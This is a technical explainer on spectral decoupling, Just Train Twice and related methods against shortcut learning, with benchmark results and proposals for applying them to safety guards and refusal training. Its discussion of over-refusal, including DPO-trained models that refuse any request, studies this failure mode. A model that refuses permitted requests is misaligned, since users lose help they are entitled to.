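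The assumption that U is close to the identity is restrictive, because it means that each feature belongs almost entirely to one example and different examples have almost nothing in common. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that a strong cue breaks this assumption by making many examples resemble each other. They built a simple linear task of this kind, and spectral decoupling still worked on it, so the theorem can't explain why the method worked there.

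### How the penalty changes the solution

Spectral decoupling replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left[\log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} z_i^2\right]$$

To see its effect, Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite training in terms of α_i = σ(−m_i), the pull of each example. Mathematicians call this the dual form of the problem. With ordinary weight decay, the pulls follow

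$$\dot\alpha = \eta\left[\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,U S^2 U^\top \alpha\right]$$

where η is the learning rate. The matrix US²U^⊤ measures how similar the examples are to each other. Its off-diagonal entries couple them, so a strong feature that raises the margins of many examples also weakens their pull. Penalising the logits brings in a factor S⁻² that cancels S², and because UU^⊤ is the identity, the equation becomes

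$$\dot\alpha_i = \eta\left[\log\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\alpha_i} - \frac{\alpha_i}{\lambda}\right]$$

Each example now settles at its own value, regardless of how strong the features are. This is the "decoupling" in the method's name, and "spectral" refers to the singular values. The decoupling applies only to the end point of training. Similar examples still affect each other along the path that gradient descent takes through the weights, which the dual equations don't describe.

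The end point is easy to compute. Since the label is +1 or −1, z² equals m², and the loss on each example is smallest when

$$\sigma(-m) = \lambda m$$

With λ = 0.1, the solution is a margin of about 1.63. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no solution.

| Penalty λ | Best margin | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% |
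| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| none | unlimited | approaches 100% |

In the example with 100 training examples, a penalty of 0.1 reverses the pull of the 95 examples where the cue is correct. At a margin of 5, each of them has a pull of 0.0067 − 0.5, or about −0.49, which pushes the model to rely less on the cue. Each counterexample has a pull of 1.49, which pushes the model the same way.

Suppose the intended feature adds h to every margin, while the cue adds c when it is right and subtracts c when it is wrong. The best margins are then

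$$h + c = 1.63 \quad\text{and}\quad h - c = 1.63$$

The only solution is c = 0, so the model ignores the cue. Puli and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models with fewer parameters than training examples. They argue that the penalty works because it makes margins equal, which a model can't do while relying on a cue that is sometimes wrong. But a large network can equalise margins while still relying on the cue, by memorising the counterexamples to raise their margins.

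In their linear task, the cue is ten times as large as the intended feature and matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The intended feature always matches the label, and there are 298 dimensions of random noise. Standard training fitted all 1,000 training examples but scored below 40% on the test set, while spectral decoupling scored 100%.

### When the cue predicts every training label

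Removing the counterexamples from that linear task leaves only one condition, h + c = 1.63. A model can satisfy it using only the cue or only the intended feature. Both solutions have the same penalised loss, so the result depends on how fast the model learns each feature.

In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the cue's weight grows ten times as fast as the intended feature's because its input is ten times as large. The cue therefore contributes 100 times as much to the margin. The penalty scales both updates by the same factor, so this ratio stays the same as in standard training. Both weights stop growing when the margins reach 1.63. Ignoring the noise, the cue then contributes about 1.62 and the intended feature about 0.016, so the model would misclassify every counterexample it was later given.

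This is consistent with the decoupling result, because the singular value decomposition combines two properties into one feature when they agree on every training example. In the theory, spectral decoupling can separate that feature from others, but not the two properties within it.

The penalty can still favour one property over another if their strengths vary from example to example. If some harmful prompts contain one alarming word and others contain five, relying on the word count gives those prompts unequal margins, so the penalty favours a property whose strength varies less. That would help if the model represented harmfulness as simply present or absent. But if it represented harmfulness by degree and the cue was a fixed phrase, the penalty would favour the cue.

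Pezeshki and colleagues, who are more hopeful, give the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network may learn to follow the arrows and never learn chess, even though the book contains the information needed to play. They see spectral decoupling as a way to recover such information. But if every diagram has an arrow, the network can reach the ideal margin on every example by following the arrows, without learning chess.

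In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) tested this case directly. They made images out of four blocks, each from a different dataset, and every block predicted the label in the training data. Each test set kept one block predictive and randomised the other three, with chance accuracy at 50%.

| Informative block | Standard training | Spectral decoupling | Trained with only this block informative |
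|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 50.0% | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 50.7% | 77.4% |
| Photographed objects | 50.1% | 49.9% | 68.7% |

These are the best scores from sets of 32 models. The last column shows that the same small network could learn every block. With the penalty, it still used only the digits.

### The original benchmark results

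On Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues pooled two training sets in which colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time. In the test set, colour matched the label 10% of the time. The dataset's designers had also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that read every digit correctly would score 75%.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.1% | 23.7% |
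| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation is designed to find features that predict the label equally well in several training sets, so it requires a record of which set each example came from. Spectral decoupling performed as well without that information. But the researchers chose its settings using the test environment, as they did for the other methods, and warn that the result shows only that the penalty can affect which features a network learns.

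The gain depends on how the training ran as well as on the penalised loss. In the pooled training data, assuming the two sets are equal in size, colour matches the label 85% of the time and digit shape 75%. When the two disagree, colour is right in about 65% of cases. An ideal classifier would therefore follow colour in those cases, and the penalty would only make it less confident. But a network that scores 68.4% on the test set must usually follow shape instead. After searching for settings, the researchers switched the penalty on at step 450, about when ordinary overfitting began. They suggest that a developer could time the penalty by the start of overfitting, without looking at the test set.

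To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers removed either the colour or the digits from the test images. On blank coloured images, standard training and spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, which shows that both networks had learned colour. The standard network was completely certain of its predictions, with an entropy of 0.00, while the penalised network's predictions had an entropy of 0.41. If entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, 0.41 corresponds to a probability of about 86%, close to how often colour matched the label in training.

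When both colour and digits were present, the standard network scored 23.9% and the penalised one 67.2%. The penalised network still used colour, but relied on it less than on the digit's shape. Invariant risk minimisation reduced reliance on colour further, scoring 49.6% on the blank images, close to chance.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. Group DRO reached 87.78% on the worst group. The CelebA result used a different penalty:

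$$\frac{\lambda_y}{2}\left(z-\gamma_y\right)^2$$

It pulls the outputs towards a target γ instead of zero. Each class has its own target and its own strength λ, so a developer must choose four hyperparameters. The best values were λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for dark hair, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond hair.

The researchers chose these values for their worst-group performance, so the examples used in the search needed group labels. Separate settings for each class can also correct for the rarity of blond hair, and blond men are the worst group. Some of the 43-point gain may therefore come from balancing the classes. Applying the same class correction to standard training would show how much.

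### Later comparisons

Puli and colleagues compared spectral decoupling with standard training on three of the usual benchmarks. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both methods and again gave the penalty separate settings for each class. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs.

| Method and tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
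| Spectral decoupling, with group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Standard, without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

With group labels for tuning, the gain on CelebA shrinks from 43 points to about 9, because standard training does far better than in the original paper while the penalised model scores about the same. Changing only the learning rate and weight decay shifted standard training's worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. The CelebA comparison remains uncertain because the standard training result had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The gain on Waterbirds is clearer. With group labels, spectral decoupling also matched or beat *Just Train Twice* on all three benchmarks.

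CivilComments is the only language task here. The ten-point gain on it is hard to interpret because simply balancing the two labels also works well on this benchmark. The class-specific penalty may therefore have helped the model find the rarer toxic comments without making it rely less on identity words.

Three other losses that limit large margins gave similar results. On Waterbirds, they scored between 75.9% and 78.6% when tuned with group labels. This supports the view that limiting margins matters more than the particular decoupling in Pezeshki and colleagues' equations.

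Teney and colleagues also tried the penalty on two image datasets. The first tests whether classifiers can recognize a person's activity when the location has changed, for example climbing on ice instead of rock. The penalty raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 64.3%. The second tests whether classifiers trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches also work on art paintings. Accuracy there was nearly the same without the penalty (84.48%) and with it (84.46%). Rankings on one benchmark may not hold on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published results and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

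In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) added an artificial cue to images of prostate tissue by cutting 16 small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, they cut the squares out of every cancerous image and none of the benign ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Share of cancers found |
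|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| Spectral decoupling | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, squares in every training image | 87.5% | 83.2% |

Most training images had no squares, so the network had to learn what cancer looks like to classify them. The data also contained thousands of cancerous images with squares. These conditions favour the penalty, but the simple version gave no improvement. The gain came from the version with four hyperparameters, whose values the researchers tuned on the test images. Small changes to these values reduced accuracy significantly.

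The same study trained classifiers for prostate cancer and COVID-19 and tested them on data from other sources. Networks trained with the penalty did up to 9.5 percentage points better. The researchers searched only a small grid of settings, and the simple penalty was enough for prostate cancer. These results are better evidence of practical value than the experiment with planted squares, but nobody knows which cues, if any, the networks stopped using.

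### Which logits to penalise in a language model

No published study appears to have added spectral decoupling to safety fine-tuning. To try it, a developer would first have to decide which outputs to penalise.

A safety guard's class scores are the closest match to the original setting. If the guard writes its verdict as a token, the difference between the two verdict tokens' logits can serve as the margin.

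Spectral decoupling may still fail because of the training data. WildGuardMix has no harmful responses that contain a refusal, so a guard could learn to label every refusal unharmful and judge the content only when there is no refusal. This rule fits all the labelled responses to harmful prompts and can give them equal margins, which leaves no imbalance for the penalty to correct. GR-Train would be a better dataset to start with because it has 114 harmful responses that contain a refusal. Researchers could train the same guard on it with and without the penalty, then repeat Feng and colleagues' test, which inserts refusal phrases and control sentences.

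The penalty also changes what the guard's scores mean. With λ = 0.1, the training loss is lowest when the guard gives the correct class a probability of 84%. A service that blocks a response only when the guard's score is at least 90% would block almost nothing until someone lowered the threshold.

A reward model trained on pairs of responses usually has the loss −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the score of the preferred response and r⁻ the score of the other. The difference acts as a margin, like the bracketed term in the DPO loss. Penalising its square would push every pair towards the same difference. That makes sense if responses are judged only as safe or unsafe, but less sense if some are slightly better than their rivals and others are far better. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of each group of answers, so shrinking them all by the same factor would have no effect. The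 penalty would matter there only if it changed the ranking of answers or the relative gaps between their rewards.

Penalising confident outputs on the first response tokens would act where many refusals begin. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the gradient from supervised fine-tuning and DPO is concentrated on the early tokens that start a refusal. *GradShield* (2026) gives related evidence from three safety-trained models, whose most common first token in response to harmful prompts was "I" before further fine-tuning. A score based on the first token's logits fell as harmful fine-tuning made attacks more successful.

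Lower confidence at this point could be dangerous. If the model chooses between a refusal opening and a compliant one, the ideal margin at λ = 0.1 leaves a 16% chance of the compliant opening on a harmful request. At λ = 0.01 the chance is about 3%. A bird classifier can give the same label despite that loss of confidence, but a chatbot samples its words, so lower confidence changes what it writes. Always taking the most probable token would avoid this problem, but it would also change how the model generates all its text.

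A language model needs to make some very confident predictions, for example to finish a word it has half written. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token's logit must be 13.7 higher than the others to give it a probability of 90%, assuming the others are all equal. A lead of 1.63 would give it a probability of about 0.005%. A penalty strong enough to cap confidence as it does in a two-class model would therefore ruin the text the model generates.

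The penalty's strength also depends on how the code adds it up. Pohjonen and colleagues' version averages over all the logits, which makes little difference with two classes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, averaging divides the penalty on one large logit by 100,000, so it may have almost no effect on the token that matters.

Two existing methods also act on token probabilities or logits, but they aim to preserve a model's existing refusals. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) penalises changes in the logits of chosen safety tokens while a developer fine-tunes a model for another task. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reduces a token's gradient as its probability moves away from its value under the original safety-trained model. If the original model refuses because of an alarming word, both methods may preserve that shortcut too.

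### Other uses of the term in language-model research

Several papers on language models use "gradient starvation" for other mechanisms, and spectral decoupling would not necessarily help with those. In Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, the term means that common, easy tokens take up most of the training effort, so that the model learns too little from the rare tokens that decide whether an answer is right. This position paper proposes a weight Φ for each token:

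$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \Phi(x_t)\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Easy tokens get small weights and informative ones get large weights. Shen and colleagues cite Pezeshki and colleagues, but Shen and colleagues' formula makes the average gradient much larger for easy tokens than for hard ones, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues argue that an example the model has mastered has almost no gradient. The two accounts can agree early in training, or if "larger" refers to the total over many easy tokens, but not for a single token the model already predicts with near certainty.

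A token weight changes how fast the model learns each token but doesn't stop its confidence from growing, whereas a logit penalty limits that confidence. Puli and colleagues note that in linear models that can fit all the training data, reweighting the examples leads to the same final classifier as standard training. In safety training, the opening words of a refusal are common and easy to predict, so a rule that reduces the weight of such tokens could weaken training at the point where the model decides whether to refuse.

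*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the term for differences in curvature, or how sharply the loss changes along different parameter directions. It assumes that curvature is much higher along directions that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning, so syntax dominates the updates. This could happen even when every margin is small, and capping the logits might not change it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term for groups of answers that all pass or all fail, which made up 69% of the groups in one logged run. These groups provide no signal because their rewards are identical, so the remedy has to change the rewards, how the algorithm compares them, or the choice of prompts.

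## Retraining on the examples a first model gets wrong

In Just Train Twice (JTT), a developer trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeat those examples many times. If the first model has mainly learned the shortcut, its errors will include most of the examples where the shortcut fails, so the developer doesn't have to label the training set by group. Its errors also include examples with rare or wrong labels, which account for some of the method's gains and for its worst failures. No published study appears to have tested JTT on safety fine-tuning.

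### The procedure

Liu and colleagues describe it in four steps:

1. Train a first model with the ordinary loss and stop after T epochs (passes over the training set).
2. Run this model on the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These form the error set, E.
3. Build a second training set that contains each example in E k times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on the second set with the ordinary loss.

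The second model therefore minimises

$$k\sum_{i \in E}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \sum_{i \notin E}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. In 930 of them the cue and the intended feature both match the label, 50 are counterexamples, and 20 have a wrong label that neither the cue nor the intended feature predicts. The first model gets 40 of the counterexamples and all 20 mislabelled examples wrong. With k = 20, the data change as follows:

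| Examples | First training set | Error set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and feature match the label | 930 (93%) | 0 | 930 (43%) |
| Counterexamples | 50 (5%) | 40 | 810 (38%) |
| Mislabelled | 20 (2%) | 20 | 400 (19%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 2,140 |

In the first set, the cue predicts the label 93% of the time and the intended feature 98%, so a model gains little by switching to the intended feature. In the second set, the cue predicts the label 43% of the time and the intended feature 81%. A factor of 100 would be too large, because with two classes, a model that used the cue in reverse would then match 87% of the labels, compared with 71% for the intended feature.

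The number of epochs T for which the first model trains also matters. If it stops too early, it hasn't learned the cue yet and its errors have little to do with counterexamples. If it trains too long, it memorises the counterexamples and the error set shrinks. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 and lower on either side. Liu and colleagues chose the T and factor k with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which were 60 epochs and a factor of 100 for Waterbirds, 1 epoch and a factor of 50 for CelebA, and 2 epochs and a factor of 6 for MultiNLI and CivilComments.

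### Why early errors tend to be counterexamples

The evidence for this comes largely from JTT's forerunner, *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. Networks trained to predict the digit scored 50.3% on balanced test images, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. When the label was colour and the cue was the digit, accuracy stayed near 100%. The networks relied on the cue only when it was easier to learn than the label.

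In the harmful case, the loss on examples that agree with the cue quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on counterexamples rose at first, because a network that has just learned the cue is confidently wrong about them. It began to fall only after the other loss was near zero. If the first model's training stops after the loss on agreeing examples nears zero but before the loss on counterexamples starts to fall, the model misclassifies many counterexamples and few other examples.

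Pretrained language models can show a similar delay. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) tracked BERT as it learned MultiNLI. The counterexamples were sentence pairs that share many words even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, and accuracy on them levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all pairs.

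### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues' method trains two networks at the same time. The first uses a loss that exaggerates its early preferences:

$$\ell_B = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so the network learns most from examples it already gets right. Early in training, those are the examples that agree with the cue.

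The second network uses the ordinary loss, but gives each example a weight that depends on both networks' losses:

$$w = \frac{\ell(\text{biased})}{\ell(\text{biased}) + \ell(\text{debiased})}$$

Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 50%. If the biased network gives it 99%, the weight is about 0.01. If the biased network gives it 1%, as it might on a counterexample, the weight is 0.87.

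The table gives accuracy on balanced test images of coloured digits. Group DRO had the colour labels, and Learning from Failure did not.

| Training images where colour matches the digit | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

JTT replaces the special loss and the changing weights with one ordinary model and one fixed list of errors.

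### Results on the benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and the last column gives the share of the gap between standard training and group DRO that JTT closes.

| Benchmark | Standard training | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
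| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap, although the high figure for CivilComments raises that average. On MultiNLI, the other language task, JTT closes less than half. It also lowers average accuracy, from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA and from 82.4% to 78.6% on MultiNLI.

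JTT needs group labels only for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and Learning from Failure's fell to 44.1% and 24.4%, respectively. All four figures are below those of standard training tuned with group labels. But the labelled validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled images, though only 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough.

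Someone still has to know the cue to label even 119 images, and choosing settings without group labels is a separate problem.

### What the error sets contain

Liu and colleagues used the benchmarks' group labels to check which examples the first model got wrong. The last column follows from the other three.

| Benchmark | Worst group as share of training data | Worst group as share of error set | Share of worst group in error set | Error set as share of training data |
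|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | about 5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | about 11% |

The error sets contain most of the worst group but also many other examples. On MultiNLI, the first model got about 30% of the training pairs wrong, so JTT mostly repeated pairs that were hard for other reasons. This may be why JTT helped least on this dataset.

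On Waterbirds, slightly more than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, whose background predicts the correct label. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set is blond women, whom the gender cue also classifies correctly. The first model probably gets these examples wrong because their labels are rare. Only 23% of the training birds are waterbirds, and 15% of the faces have blond hair.

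In the extreme case, CivilComments, Liu and colleagues' figures imply that the first model missed about 96% of the toxic comments in every identity group and misclassified at most about 1% of the harmless ones. It had learned to label nearly everything harmless, so repeating its errors meant repeating the toxic comments. JTT is therefore close to label balancing on this benchmark, which explains why the two perform about equally well.

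Correcting for rare labels also accounts for a good part of JTT's gains elsewhere. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues used the group labels to repeat only true counterexamples, worst-group accuracy was just 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. A gain from JTT therefore doesn't prove that the first model found the shortcut. Comparing JTT with label balancing would help show how much of the gain comes from correcting for rare labels.

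The specific examples in the error set matter less than how many come from each group. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

Recomputing the list from the second model's errors every 10 or 20 epochs, instead of keeping it fixed, lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1% and 72.1%. Updates every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm (86.8% and 88.6%). Frequent updates probably fail because a counterexample loses its extra weight as soon as the model gets it right, and the model can then return to the shortcut.

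### Training data without counterexamples

If the cue predicts every training label, a first model that has learned the cue makes no errors, so the second round of training only repeats the first. If the first model's training is stopped earlier, its errors are examples in which the cue is faint or the model hasn't yet learned it, and repeating those examples teaches the cue more thoroughly.

None of the harmful responses in WildGuardMix contains a refusal, so JTT would have no useful examples to repeat. The developer would need new examples, such as the harmless prompts that Xue and colleagues generate from the cues in harmful prompts.

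Retraining may not be enough when there are very few counterexamples, because repeating five examples twenty times doesn't provide the variety of a hundred different ones. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) removed most examples of certain labels from two datasets for recognising names in text. BERT needed at least 25 examples of a rare label to begin learning it in one dataset and almost 50 in the other. These were rare labels rather than counterexamples, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

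### Wrong labels

In both mislabelled examples and real counterexamples, the cue points away from the recorded label, so the first model tends to get both wrong and JTT upweights both. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) measured the effect on Waterbirds and CelebA. With clean labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy was above 82% on both datasets. With 10% label noise, it was 56.5% on one and 74.8% on the other. With 20% noise, it was 6.0% and 24.5%, although the 24.5% figure varied widely between runs.

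At 20% noise, average accuracy was also only 13.5% and 35.7%. Guessing between two classes would give 50%, so the models had learned to give wrong answers. This happened because retraining gives extra weight to mislabeled examples. If 200 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels and the first model predicts the true class for all 1,000, those 200 count as errors. Repeating them 50 times produces 10,000 entries with wrong labels, against 800 with correct ones.

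Training the first model with a loss function that tolerates label noise doesn't keep mislabelled examples out of the error set. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) points out that the model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels, so those examples still count as errors. The same problem affects methods that use a first model's errors to retrain only the last layer, such as automatic feature reweighting. The 2024 paper first cleans the labels using each example's nearest neighbours. This could introduce new label errors if the neighbours are similar mainly because they share the shortcut feature. For example, a waterbird in a forest might have mostly landbirds as neighbours, and the cleaning step could relabel it as a landbird.

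Another option is to prune the error set before repeating it. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) found mislabeled examples in JTT's error sets for MultiNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In one example, the annotator had marked the claim that effective treatments already existed as following from a statement that there were no promising ones. The first model had correctly predicted a contradiction. Removing examples that lay unusually far from the rest of the data improved either worst-group or overall accuracy on both datasets. True counterexamples to the shortcut can also be unusual, so strict pruning may remove the examples that JTT is meant to repeat.

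### When the first model makes too few errors

Large pretrained models can fit a small fine-tuning set within a few passes. If a model fits the counterexamples as fast as everything else, JTT cannot collect them as errors. Even BERT shows signs of this. *Memorisation versus Generalisation* found that BERT learns and generalises very early in training. Liu and colleagues got the best results on both language benchmarks by training the first model for two epochs with a simpler optimiser than the second model's.

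A developer could make the first model smaller, stop its training partway through the first epoch, or train it on half the data and collect its errors on the other half. With the last option, the model can't have memorised the examples it gets wrong. A smaller model may depend on different cues from the large one, so its errors may be the wrong examples to repeat in retraining.

If the first model's error set is empty, the model may have memorised the counterexamples, or it may have learned the intended feature and need no repair. Testing it on new counterexamples would distinguish the two.

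### Errors in a safety-tuned model

JTT can be applied to a safety guard without changes, because the guard's errors are its wrong verdicts. Suppose a first guard misclassified 100 of the 114 harmful responses in GR-Train that contain a refusal, and none of the unharmful ones. Upweighting those 100 errors by a factor of 20 would raise the harmful share of responses containing a refusal from 0.6% to about 9%. Feng and colleagues' insertion test could then measure whether the second guard still treats refusal phrases as evidence that a response is unharmful.

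A chat model outputs text rather than a class label, so the developer first has to define an error. The loss on the reference response is a poor measure, because a model that correctly refuses in different words can still have a high loss. It is better to sample several responses to each training prompt, have a judge decide whether each one complies or refuses, and count those that conflict with the prompt's label as mistakes. Because responses to the same prompt vary, the developer also has to choose how many mistakes make the prompt an error, such as at least half of the samples.

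The judge can be a person, a language model or a safety guard. Guards take little compute, but one that relies on refusal phrases could miss harmful instructions that follow a refusal, which would keep the prompt out of the error set. Prompt labels also add noise because people disagree about which requests are harmful. Checking the error set by hand would be worthwhile and take much less work than checking all the training data.

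The error set should include both harmful compliance and over-refusal, since a model that relies on an alarming word makes both kinds of error. If the developer repeats only the prompts that led to harmful compliance, the target for every repeated example is a refusal, and the second model may simply refuse more often.

Related work on safety training supports this concern. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) used DPO with a refusal as the preferred response in every safety pair, and warns that a model trained this way may refuse any request. Over-refusal depended on the model's size and family, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the safest model, over-refused most. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, describes how the developers separated the examples to refuse from the examples to answer so that they could balance the two. They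 used supervised fine-tuning mainly for the examples to refuse and preference tuning for the examples to answer.

Repeating one response 20 times may teach a language model its exact wording. The Waterbirds swap suggests adding new prompts of the same kind as the errors instead. *FalseReject* (2025), which provides training data against over-refusal, fine-tuned base models that had no earlier safety training, so that built-in refusals would not confound the comparison. A test of JTT should also start from such models, or the first model's errors may come from shortcuts it learned in earlier training.

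To choose T and k, the developer needs a small validation set with harmless prompts that contain the alarming word and harmful prompts that don't. The best settings maximise the lower of the accuracies on these two groups. Choosing them by average accuracy would risk the failure that Liu and colleagues saw on images.

With DPO, an error can be defined more simply as a pair whose margin is still negative after the first round. But this margin is relative to the reference model, so a positive value means only that training has moved the model towards the preferred response. The model may still be more likely to produce the other one.

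### Related methods with other targets

Several methods for language models also give extra weight to failures or difficult groups, but they were built for other problems:

| Method | What it emphasises | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and retraining | Prompts that make the current model fail | Whatever failures the testers look for |
| Robust preference optimisation | Groups or preference pairs with high loss | Changed preferences, new kinds of prompt or wrong labels |
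| Difficulty-grouped reinforcement learning | Problems the model often fails | Hard reasoning problems |
| Vulnerability-aware alignment | Safety examples that later fine-tuning undoes | Forgetting |

In red-teaming, people or other models search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and developers add those prompts to the training data with better responses. Unlike JTT, this can supply counterexamples that the original data lack, but red-teaming targets a shortcut only if the testers look for one. If they search only for harmful compliance, each round adds more refusals and can strengthen the model's reliance on a cue that the attack prompts share.

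#### Robust preference optimisation

Group robust preference optimisation applies group DRO to preference pairs. It computes a separate DPO loss for each group and minimises the weighted sum of these losses under the worst possible weights. Its usual purpose is to serve people with different preferences. It could target a shortcut if the groups were combinations of harmfulness and cue, but someone would have to provide those labels.

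Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do without groups. They minimise the highest average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the training data. Their target is a change in users' preferences after deployment. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, the worst distribution gives each example z a weight proportional to

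$$e^{\eta\,\ell(\theta, z)}$$

where η sets how strongly loss affects weight. With η = 1, an example with a loss of 5 gets 134 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1.

This has the same weakness as JTT's error set, because mislabelled pairs also have high losses. In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent these pairs from dominating. They train a classifier to recognise responses that people preferred, and reduce the weight of examples that don't resemble them. They designed the method to address the difference between synthetic and human-preferred responses. Adding it to DPO raised the win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 74.8% to 75.4% for Mistral-7B, a gain within the variation between runs. In safety data, the classifier could learn to recognise preferred responses by their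 refusal phrases, and the weights would then reinforce the shortcut.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three changes to DPO. They reweight groups, make small adversarial changes to the numerical representation of the prompt, and penalise large positive margins. The penalty assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the preference labels might be wrong, and gives each pair a finite best margin:

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

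With ρ = 0.05, the best margin is 2.94. The method is close to applying spectral decoupling to DPO, although Jian and Yang derive it from label noise.

They tested each part on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using six groups that a clustering algorithm had found in a dataset of emotional text. The table gives the share of preference pairs that the model ranked correctly in the group where it did worst.

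| Method | Same mix of groups as in training | Changed mix |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting only | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| Margin penalty only | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Prompt changes only | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| All three | 85.1% | 81.7% |

Group reweighting alone made almost no difference, and most of the gain came from the prompt changes. Clusters of similar text don't necessarily separate counterexamples from other pairs, so this result isn't evidence against group reweighting for shortcuts. But a developer can't expect automatic clusters to replace group labels.

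#### Difficulty-grouped reinforcement learning

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort prompts by how often the model has recently solved them and give more weight to groups with high loss. Three Qwen3 models trained this way solved 9% to 13% more math problems within eight attempts than the same models trained with ordinary GRPO. The method targets hard problems, which don't necessarily contain misleading cues.

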